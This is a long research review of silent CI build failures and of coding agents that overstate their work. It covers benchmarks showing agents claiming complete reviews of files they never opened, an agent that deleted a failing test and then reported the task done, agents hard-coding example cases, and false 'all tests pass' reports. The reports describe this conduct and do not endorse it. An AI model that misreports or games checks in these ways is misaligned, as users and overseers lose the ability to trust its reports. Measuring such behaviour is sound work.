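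To confirm that the code was unused, the researchers replaced it with functions that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same replacement made 12 of the 29 tests fail. A reviewer could make this check in a few minutes.

Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents did make the demo behave correctly. The false success was in the work report. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table with sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed. But everything it had written was in one 1,758-line demo file, and there was no library.

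The experiment covers one task and three runs per condition, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere. But the cause is clear. The user wanted working behaviour in a reusable package, and the tests measured only the behaviour.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

Tests also leave out things that maintainers care about. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

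The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR used this as its baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than on the benchmark's tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

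The models benefited because maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. But the models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would, which put them at a disadvantage. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

Some patches were rejected because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, and others only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first group shows that the tests had passed faulty work, since a badly written patch may still work.

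## How often do build jobs succeed without doing their work?

Nobody has measured the rate directly. A silent failure gets the same green mark as a real success and often leaves no trace in the log, so researchers have counted things that are easier to find, such as jobs that somebody reran even though they were marked successful.

Aïdasso and colleagues collected the build history of 81 projects at TELUS from February 2018 to July 2024. Of the 142,387 jobs that ran, 106,678 succeeded. The researchers looked for jobs that a developer had rerun on the same commit, with no change to the code or the build script. TELUS engineers had said they rerun a successful job when it hasn't done its work, so the researchers treated every successful job that was rerun as a silent failure.

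Suppose a job that publishes the web shop's container image reports success, but no new image appears. A developer reruns it and gets the same result, but the third run publishes the image. The study counts this as two silent failures and one real success.

By this method, 11,808 jobs failed silently, or 11% of all jobs marked successful. The table compares them with the failed and cancelled jobs that developers reran. The third column is calculated from the study's totals.

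| Result before the rerun | Share of all reruns | Share of jobs with this result that developers reran | Median delay before the rerun | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 11% | 6.9 hours | 4.6 days |
| Failure | 44% | about 34% | 11.4 minutes | 13.3 hours |
| Cancelled | 5% | about 20% | 8.4 minutes | 1.3 days |

A failed job at TELUS was about three times as likely to be rerun as a successful one. The researchers find it intriguing that successes still account for more reruns than failures do, but TELUS had more than three times as many successful jobs as failed ones.

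Reruns of successful jobs used 29 days and 13 hours of server time, 48% of the total for all reruns. That seems small for 81 projects over more than six years, although the paper calls it substantial. The average rerun took less than four minutes. The delays probably cost TELUS more than the server time did.

Developers started 31% of the reruns within 15 minutes of the successful job and another 31% only after two days. According to TELUS developers, the quick reruns happen when somebody already suspects a problem and is watching for the new version to appear. In the slow cases, either nobody noticed the problem for a long time or the infrastructure team had to diagnose it first.

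The paper gives two figures for the share of reruns of successful jobs that came more than a day after the success, 35% in its summary and 52% in its detailed results. Half of all the reruns came within 6.9 hours, so the 52% can't be right, though the 35% could be.

### Does a rerun mean that the job failed?

A developer may have other reasons to rerun a successful job, even when the first run did its work. The researchers mention redeploying the software after a scheduled cleanup of the environment. Somebody might also want to recreate a file that the server has since deleted, or repeat a flaky test before trusting it. The long delays don't show that the first run failed to do its work, since a rerun two days later could mean either that somebody discovered a problem late or that circumstances had changed.

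The researchers expect such cases to be rare because rerunning a successful job goes against good practice, and TELUS engineers agreed with their interpretation. But the researchers didn't check a sample of the rerun jobs to see whether those jobs had failed to do their work.

The 11% could also be too low. It leaves out silent failures that nobody noticed, and those that a developer fixed by changing the script, since the next run belonged to a new commit. Reruns are better at revealing intermittent problems, such as a failed upload, than permanent faults, such as a script that ends in `|| true`.

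Researchers could measure how often this happens by taking a random sample of jobs marked successful and checking whether each produced what it should have. For jobs that publish container images, they would check whether the new image was in the store.

The study's statistics give another reason for caution. The researchers modeled which successful jobs get rerun and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If developers rerun 11% of one kind of job, an odds ratio of 1.89 means that they rerun about 19% of the other kind.

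| Factor | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| More reruns among the author's last five jobs | One unit less | 2.17 |
| Testing job | Deployment or release job | 1.89 |
| Static analysis job, which inspects code without running it | Deployment or release job | 1.49 |
| Project written mainly in Shell | Project written mainly in Python | 1.17 |
| Author with a larger share of the project's commits | One unit less | 0.86 |
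| Job on a branch for a single feature | Job on the shared development branch | 0.53 |

The researchers also tested how much each factor adds to the model, which is a better guide to its importance than the size of its ratio. The author's recent reruns scored 6,239, far ahead of feature branches (2,063) and testing jobs (1,395). The ratios are hard to compare because the researchers probably rescaled their variables. The model gives a ratio of 1.13 for a project's number of commits, for example, which can't mean 13% higher odds for every extra commit.

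The strongest predictor is therefore the developer's habit of rerunning jobs. Whether a cache upload fails shouldn't depend on how readily the developer reruns jobs, so some of the 11% probably reflects differences between people. The researchers suggest instead that a developer with many recent reruns may be working on a change that has run into unreliable jobs. That is plausible, but part of the link also comes from how reruns are counted. If a developer reruns one job five times, the early reruns count as part of the developer's recent history when the model is applied to the later ones.

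The model is good at predicting which successful jobs developers will rerun. Given one job that was rerun and one that wasn't, it gives the rerun job the higher probability 85% of the time. But whether a job was rerun doesn't establish whether it had completed its work.

### Reruns in open-source projects

Aïdasso and colleagues repeated the analysis on 198,146 jobs from eight popular open-source projects that use GitLab. Reruns made up 7.95% of the jobs, about half the 16.23% at TELUS. The model ranked pairs of jobs correctly 97% of the time, and testing and static analysis again influenced which successful jobs developers reran. The replication shows that the pattern of reruns isn't unique to one company. Like the original analysis, it assumes that the first runs had failed and can't confirm it.

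Reruns of successful builds appear to have been much rarer in earlier data from Travis CI, once the most popular CI service among GitHub projects. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) found that developers restarted 1.7% of builds. According to Aïdasso and colleagues, only 17% of those restarts followed a success. If so, about 0.3% of all builds were successes that developers restarted, compared with 8.3% of all jobs at TELUS.

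The comparison is rough, since a build can contain several jobs and the Travis CI study may have missed builds that developers restarted quickly, but the gap is large. Companies that run their own CI servers may have more silent failures, as the TELUS study argues, or their developers may rerun jobs more freely. *Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (Wilson, 2021) gives the main reasons for restarts in the open-source study as failing tests, network problems and service limits such as job timeouts, all of which are ordinary visible failures.

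The newer *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects, collected between September 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 155,488 (3.2%) had more than one run. But GitHub had held back about two-thirds of those until a maintainer approved them, for example because they came from a first-time contributor. GitHub records the run after approval as a rerun, although nobody doubted an earlier result. Without these builds, the rate falls to 1.1%.

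Of the 52,610 builds left after removing the approvals, 67.73% had a job that failed on one run and succeeded on another. These builds are only a third of all the rerun builds, though the paper's summary reads as if the percentage applied to all of them.

Ge and Zhang were looking for flaky builds and measured how often a rerun changes a job's status. This method can't identify most silent failures. In the container example, all three runs have the status "success", so the status doesn't change when the image is finally published. Counting silent failures would require comparing what each run produced.

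### What causes silent failures?

Aïdasso and colleagues also searched GitLab's public issue tracker for phrases such as "job succeeds but fails". They kept 92 issues that described a failure inside a job marked as successful. Two researchers independently sorted these issues by cause and agreed almost completely.

In the table, an artifact is a file that a job stores for people or later jobs to use, such as a test report. A cache holds copies of files that jobs need repeatedly, such as outside libraries. A runner is the program that carries out jobs on a machine.

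| Cause | Issues | Fixes and workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with artifacts | 26 | Make jobs that need an artifact depend on the job that produces it; raise the size limit for uploads; correct storage paths; fail the job if the artifact is missing |
| Caching errors | 21 | Check access to storage and how long it keeps files; free disk space; prevent cache files from overwriting one another; upgrade the caching system |
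| Ignored nonzero exit codes | 17 | Add `set -e`; make a fresh copy of the repository for each job; avoid `exit` inside `if`–`else` blocks in PowerShell; in Dockerfiles, load scripts with `source` |
| Infrastructure settings | 10 | Raise time limits and queue sizes; set how much memory and processing power jobs can use |
| Failed security scans | 7 | Install software that the scanner needs; upgrade or replace the scanner |
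| Scripts that never ran | 7 | Check whether something overrides the container's start command; update the runner |
| Problems after deployment | 6 | Check the environment's name and address; check that the new container is healthy |
| Ignored test failures | 3 | Add a step that looks for failed tests in the report; set the correct error level in WinBatch scripts |
| Silenced `curl` errors | 3 | Remove the `--silent` option; send an email if the command fails |
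| Invalid CI variables | 2 | Check where each variable applies; turn variable expansion on or off |
| Syntax errors in CI settings | 1 | Avoid splitting the settings across several files |

The counts add up to 103 because some issues had more than one cause.

In one of the caching cases, a job failed to upload its cache and the log contained no error or warning. In another issue, a job in GitLab's own project was supposed to send a report when a build failed, but the request was rejected and the only sign in the log was the text `invalid_blocks`. TELUS engineers described a test job that used its cache to decide which files to check and silently skipped some that contained bugs.

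Not all the fixes make the job fail. `--silent` hides `curl`'s messages but doesn't change its exit code, so removing it helps only somebody who reads the log. Sending an email can even hide the failure from the CI server:

```bash
curl --fail "$URL" || send_email                 # email sent: returns 0
curl --fail "$URL" || { send_email; exit 1; }    # returns 1
```

The second line sends the same email and still fails the job.

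The table shows what can go wrong, but not what share of silent failures each cause accounts for. The researchers found the issues by searching for descriptions of silent failures, so they have no count of the jobs that worked. They also searched GitLab's own issue tracker, where faults in artifacts and caches are likely to be reported because those are GitLab features. A team that finds a missing `pipefail` in its own script has no reason to report it to GitLab, so ignored exit codes may well cause a larger share of silent failures than the 17 of 92 issues found here.

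### Failures that teams chose to ignore

Older studies measured a different problem, in which the CI service correctly records that a job failed but still passes the build. Travis CI, like GitLab, had an `allow_failure` setting for this. *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) examined 3.7 million jobs from 1,276 open-source projects on Travis CI. Of 496,240 passing builds, 59,904 (12%) contained at least one failed job that the team had told the service to ignore. In the typical affected build, a quarter of the jobs had failed this way.

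Later papers sometimes misstate what the 12% is a share of. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BUILDPREDICTOR* (Macho and Stengg, 2026) gives it as a share of all builds in the original study, which Macho co-wrote. The 12% is a share of passing builds only, and the figure for all builds is about 9%.

The 12% and the 11% from TELUS measure different things. The Travis CI jobs had a failed status that anyone could look up, while the TELUS jobs had a successful one. Many of the ignored failures were also harmless. For example, the `rubycas-client` team ignored failures in 33 of the project's 38 jobs while adding support for more versions of Ruby and Rails. Once those jobs passed, the team removed the setting so that later failures would block the build.

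Other teams never removed `allow_failure`. The `spreadsheet` project had it in its settings for all five years of its history, and 23 projects used it in every build in the study. A setting that made sense during an experiment can keep hiding failures after the team has forgotten about it.

For *Configuration Smells in Continuous Delivery Pipelines* (2020), Vassallo, Proksch and colleagues wrote CD-Linter, a program that searches GitLab configuration files for four kinds of bad practice. One is "Fake Success", their name for a job whose failure doesn't affect the result of the build. The program found 633 cases in 282 projects, or 5.4% of the projects it analysed. Among projects with at least 55 lines of CI settings, the share was 17%.

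These figures show how many projects allowed a failure to pass, whether or not one ever occurred. CD-Linter looked for `allow_failure: true`, so it would also miss projects that let failures pass in other ways, such as using `|| true` in their scripts.

To find out whether developers considered the setting a mistake, the researchers reported it to 27 projects, and 19 responded. Seven removed the setting and two others agreed that it was a problem, but nine rejected the report. Some of those nine didn't want a failed optional check, such as a search for outdated libraries, to hold up other work. Others hadn't finished setting up the job. One had followed GitLab's own advice for security scans, and the researchers changed CD-Linter to stop reporting such cases.

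A configuration file also doesn't show whether a job ever runs. *Beyond the YAML File*, a study of GitHub Actions, describes a repository with 13 workflow files, only two of which had any recorded runs. In another repository, the workflow for publishing the software kept failing after a certain commit, and the team eventually gave up on fixing it. GitHub reported the failure correctly every time, so this was a neglected failure rather than a false success.

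## What do coding agents report that they did not do, and how often?

When coding agents misreport their work, they most often overstate what they finished. They claim to have read files they never opened, to have completed a task when part of it is missing, or to have fixed a fault that is still there. Researchers can measure this more directly than silent failures in build jobs, because they can compare each report with the agent's transcript. Published rates vary from about 2% to 80%, largely because the studies count different things.

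### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure overclaiming. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a folder of files containing planted defects, writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped its review.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
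| Review of server and network settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's response is switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next two weeks or so of work | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success although the remote copy has failed for weeks |

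The eight proprietary models could have read everything in each folder, because the largest folder took up only 76% of the smallest context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's tools displayed at least one line that appears in no other file. This standard is generous because a single such line in a search result is enough. If an agent left any file unopened, the researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) the agent's report and a list of the opened and unopened files. The model classified whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed a complete review. The researchers collected eight such verdicts for each report, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases.

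Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. In 409 of those 774 runs, its report claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. Reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of the runs with unopened files, or about 55% of all runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left out the gap | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
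|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
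| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The middle columns show numbers of runs, out of 100 for every model except Gemini. The models' ranking depends heavily on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of a complete review, but it did not mention the gap in more than half of its runs. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed to have read everything.

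Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the release check but said its review covered all of them, "not a sample". One of the 46 unopened files contained the defect it missed.

A report can omit important information even when every statement in it is true. In another release check, GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't display its contents to the model. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 wrote in one proof review that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

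The 67.9% isn't a failure rate in itself, because someone who has to write one page about a billing service's security may reasonably skip some files. The prompt asked for an account of what was skipped, so omitting that account or giving a false one is harder to excuse.

The benchmark is lenient in other respects. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol saw 57% of the lines in one proof review but reported that it had read all 240 proofs, and the benchmark doesn't count this as misleading. The benchmark also doesn't score claims about how carefully an agent checked what it read. In a separate trial, the researchers asked a model to sign off on a single defective proof. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form, then reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

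### What the unread files contained

False claims of a complete review went together with missed defects:

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left out the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The paper's discussion describes them as 1.8 times more likely to miss at least one defect, but the figures are counts of missed defects, not of runs with a missed defect.

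Whether an agent reported a defect depended largely on whether it had seen the relevant lines, not on whether it made a false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to recognise it had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted the gap missed the most, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest, whereas a user who believes a false claim has no reason to look again.

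### Dividing the reading among subagents

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its work. To test whether this helps, the researchers ran six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
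|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews with an unopened file, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of those reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all 600 reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

With subagents, the chance that a given report was misleading fell by about a third. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because the reviews that remained incomplete were at least as likely to be misleading. But the overall drop still matters to a user, who doesn't know whether the review behind a report was complete.

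The instructions may matter as much as the subagents. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 used no subagents and left files unopened in 61 of 100 runs. When a prompt prohibited subagents and told it to do all the work itself, it left files unopened in 28 of 100. The added instruction appears to have made a large difference, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of runs were separate.

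The benchmark shows that the agent's own records, which list the files it opened, contained the relevant evidence. It doesn't show that the model consulted those records before writing its report. The paper also doesn't test whether a model can recognise its own report as misleading, a question the researchers raise separately in a post about the benchmark, *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026).

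The researchers also made the tasks demanding, using large, nested folders partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe long reviews of this kind and can't be assumed to hold for short, easy jobs. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

### What developers object to

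Records of everyday work avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but someone has to find the false reports in them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate reporting by the agent about its own work made up 22.58% of these episodes, according to Smyth and colleagues. Other episodes involved the agent misreading the project, misunderstanding the request or breaking the developer's rules.

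Developers objected less often over time, but a growing share of their objections were to inaccurate reports. This doesn't mean that inaccurate reports became more common, because the share can rise while the number falls. For example, if total objections fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 sessions and objections to inaccurate reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%.

This method can find only the false reports that somebody doubted, because developers don't object to reports they believe. If developers now check less of what agents do, objections could become rarer even if the agents haven't improved.

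### A database fix that created no tables

Yang and colleagues studied what agents get wrong, using 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' examples labelled as inaccurate reporting. They traced each passage back to SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem.

In one of these, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before the rest of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only then did the agent look at its routine again and find that it threw away every instruction to the database. In simplified Python, the mistake was roughly this:

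```python
for chunk in schema.split(";"):
    if chunk.strip().startswith("--"):   # a comment: skip it
        continue
    database.execute(chunk)
```

Every chunk began with a comment followed by an instruction to create a table, so the routine skipped them all and finished without an error. The agent did add the code, but it hadn't checked whether any table existed afterwards.

### Eleven kinds of unfaithful claim

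Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. The percentages are shares of the 339 claims, and a claim can belong to more than one subtype.

| Category and subtype | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Misreported observations** | **13.3%** | |
| Wrong quantity | 3.2% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Wrong account of an action | 3.8% | The agent reported adding a tooltip to a chart button but had only imported the code for it |
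| Wrong result of a check | 6.2% | The agent reported "All clean" when the output showed only that the check had run |
| **Misattributed evidence** | **8.3%** | |
| Wrong source | 0.9% | The agent attributed a piece of a web page to the wrong part of the program |
| Wrong object | 3.8% | The agent edited a list on the settings page and reported that the change would appear on a different card |
| Wrong version | 3.5% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had been merged over an hour before the fix existed |
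| **Overstated success** | **69.3%** | |
| Overstated completeness | 32.4% | The agent reported all changes in place, but two of the page's controls still had the old text boxes |
| Overstated handling of conditions | 20.9% | The agent raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000, but the page still asked for 100 |
| Partial result taken as proof that the whole thing works | 16.5% | A plugin started in a test with a stand-in for the real program, then hung when the user tried it |
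| **Faulty explanations** | **12.4%** | |
| Unsupported cause | 7.4% | The agent blamed silent audio on one component without isolating it from the others |
| Incorrect technical rule | 5.0% | The agent wrote that a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, and the user's output contained one |

Most of these agents had edited files, passed tests and pushed changes, but then claimed more than that work established. Someone who reads only the test results would therefore miss many of these unsupported claims.

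In the wrong-version cases, a true statement about one version can mislead readers about another. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for an older version that was still running. The new version hadn't started.

The 69.3% is the share of overstated success among claims that a user had challenged and an agent had admitted were wrong, not among all reports. It probably exaggerates how dominant overstated success is, since users notice at once when a promised feature doesn't work but may never question a wrong explanation of why it failed before. Another 56 claims were excluded because the records weren't enough to establish what had happened.

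### What happens after a challenge

The researchers followed 286 challenged cases to the end. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, and the longest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes.

The minutes cover the time the agent spent responding and running commands. They exclude the pauses before the developer's replies, so the time the developer spent reading and testing is additional.

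On the other hand, much of this effort went into finishing work that somebody would have had to do anyway. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done." The user replied that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name without success, and eventually discovered that it had pushed to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy. An accurate first report would have saved the user from discovering the problem, but the agent would still have had to push the changes to the right place.

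Yang and colleagues also classed 40.28% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% when they excluded the user's first challenge in each case. Broken software annoys users even when the agent reports it accurately, so the false claims account for only part of the difference.

### How many real reports contain a false or unsupported claim

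To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could, which left 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier records, and another verified the result.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

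The 37.24% is a rate for reports, not for claims. The researchers could determine whether 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports (nearly six per report) were faithful, and the published results for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of those claims were not. A long report has more chances to contain an unfaithful claim, so a developer can't tell from this rate how far to trust any one claim.

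The rate includes unsupported claims that may be true and harmless slips such as a wrong count. It could be too low, because claims that the records couldn't settle don't count against a report. The developers in SWE-chat work in public repositories and chose to record their sessions, so they may differ from programmers at a large company.

A narrower definition gives a much lower rate on similar data. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from the research organisation Transluce's own use of coding agents. In one session, an agent was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a failing test, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user in its final summary that the conversion was complete.

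The 2% and 37.24% figures can both be right because Zhang counted only severe cases and divided by the number of sessions, while Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim and divided by the number of reports.

### Agents commissioned to build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building, extending or improving another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Each coding agent received a written requirement and a few example cases, which it could use to test its work along the way. The researchers then ran the finished product on cases the coding agent hadn't seen.

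In 6 of 42 final reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved agents, the coding agent claimed that the work was complete, but its own records contradicted the claim. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted a partial failure.

Nine out of 61 is about 15%, which seems low beside the quality of the work. The 50 attempts to build a new agent scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases, and 20 of them scored zero. The likely reason is that a coding agent's own records can look excellent even when its product is poor:

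| Work | Example cases | Unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new agents that scored at least 90 on their examples | 90 or more | 9.9 on average |
| One extension of an existing product, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 28.3 |
| Improvements to existing agents, average gain | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

Wang and colleagues' count of nine false successes is a minimum, because it leaves out reports that the agent's own records support. For example, if a coding agent scores 95 on every case it can see and reports that the job is finished, the report isn't counted, even if the product then fails the customer's written requirements.

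Part of the gap comes from the design of the test. Each new agent had only two example cases, which covered a small part of the requirement, and the researchers designed the unseen cases to test what those examples left out. Selecting the 11 runs with the highest example scores also makes the drop look larger. The third row is a fairer comparison because the researchers drew both sets of cases from the same pool, and most of the gain still disappeared.

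Some coding agents had clearly written code to fit the examples. Of the 11, one hard-coded both of its example cases. In another run, the coding agent built an agent that looked for keywords in a task and followed prepared instructions for the kinds of task in the examples. This raised its score by 59.4 points on the examples but lowered it by 15.1 points on unseen cases.

The finished products sometimes also reported false successes. Of 33 extended agents, 13 reported outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted. One was supposed to identify which documentation pages a code change affected, but on every unseen case it left four of its five required kinds of output empty and still declared the run complete.

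### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the main rates together. The 55% and the 15% are calculated from the studies' counts.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left a file unopened | 1,140 test runs | 67.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that left out the gap or claimed a complete review | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
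| Smyth and colleagues | The same misleading reports | 1,140 test runs | about 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 435 real reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Objections to an inaccurate report | All episodes in which a developer objected | 22.58% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claims of completion that the agent's own records contradict | 61 final reports in a benchmark | about 15% |
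| Zhang | Severe misrepresentation of success | 8,600 real sessions | around 2% |

Much of the spread comes from the different denominators in the "out of" column. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% is a share of cases in which an agent had already skipped a file. Tang and colleagues' 22.58% is a share of developer complaints, so it would stay the same if inaccurate reports and all other complaints both became ten times rarer.

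The benchmark tasks also differ from everyday work. OverclaimBench uses long reviews that encourage skipping files, and *AgentSWE* uses jobs that current agents mostly fail. An agent that finishes a small, easy task has little to overstate. Everyday work includes many such tasks, but nobody has measured how many, so the benchmark rates can't be adjusted to match it.

So none of these figures is the general rate at which coding agents misreport their work. Yang and colleagues' 37.24% comes closest to showing how often an ordinary report contains something false or unsupported, because they sampled real reports whether or not anyone had complained about them. OverclaimBench is more relevant to someone relying on an agent's claim to have read a large set of files.

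The studies also cover different models. In its main experiment, *AgentSWE* ran GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Codex. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also appear in OverclaimBench. Yang and colleagues don't break down their results by model. Many of the SWE-chat sessions probably involved older models, since the paper that introduced SWE-chat dates from April 2026. Neither benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra, the newer OpenAI model on which Yang and colleagues built their detector.

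## Why do coding agents report success they have not established?

A transcript can show that an agent's report was false, but it rarely shows why the model wrote it. The agent may have received misleading output from a tool, relied on a faulty summary of its own session, learned in training that reassuring reports score well, or known that the claim was wrong. A single false report can have several of these causes. There is good evidence that tool output can mislead agents, but no good evidence of how often it does. The evidence for the other explanations is weaker.

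### Misleading output from tools

The clearest case involves `ctest`, a program that runs tests for C and C++ projects. In April 2026 a user reported that GitHub's Copilot agent had tried to run a test using a name that matched nothing. `ctest` ran no tests and returned exit code 0, the tool that connects it to the agent reported success, and the agent told the user that all tests passed. Explyt, a coding agent company that has collected public reports of such failures, writes that the tool's maintainers traced the claim to the exit code and fixed the tool. This false success can be explained without reference to the model, because a person who saw only the tool's result would probably have believed it too.

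Another report in the collection is less clear-cut. A copy command failed without a message on a Windows machine in February 2026, and Claude Code wrote "Done. The file has been saved". The user had to ask twice before the agent listed the folder and found no file. The silent failure explains why the agent had no sign of trouble, but not why it stated as fact something it could have checked with one command.

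Explyt chose these cases because they illustrate the problem, and most come from a single user, so they can't show what share of false reports begins with a misleading tool.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

The best-known example of a failed command taken for a success is weaker evidence than most retellings suggest. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, on Windows. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells his account:

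1. The agent noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. Because no such folder existed, Windows gave each file that name in turn, and each file overwrote the one before it.
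4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. It searched, found nothing, and wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically".

Overwriting of this kind is certainly possible. It happens on Linux if a script moves files one at a time:

```bash
# ../archive does not exist
for f in a.txt b.txt c.txt; do
  mv "$f" ../archive
done
echo "$?"          # 0
```

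If there is no `archive` directory, the first move renames `a.txt` to `archive`, and each of the next two overwrites that file. Every command succeeds, but only the last file moved is left. Writing `../archive/` with a final slash would make each move fail instead.

But Gemini used a single command for all the files, and it isn't clear that Windows treats that command the same way. Programmers disagreed about this on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. One wrote that Windows refuses such a command with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, and that the session's output showed no such file. Two commenters looked for the behaviour in the Microsoft documentation that Gupta had cited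 and couldn't find it.

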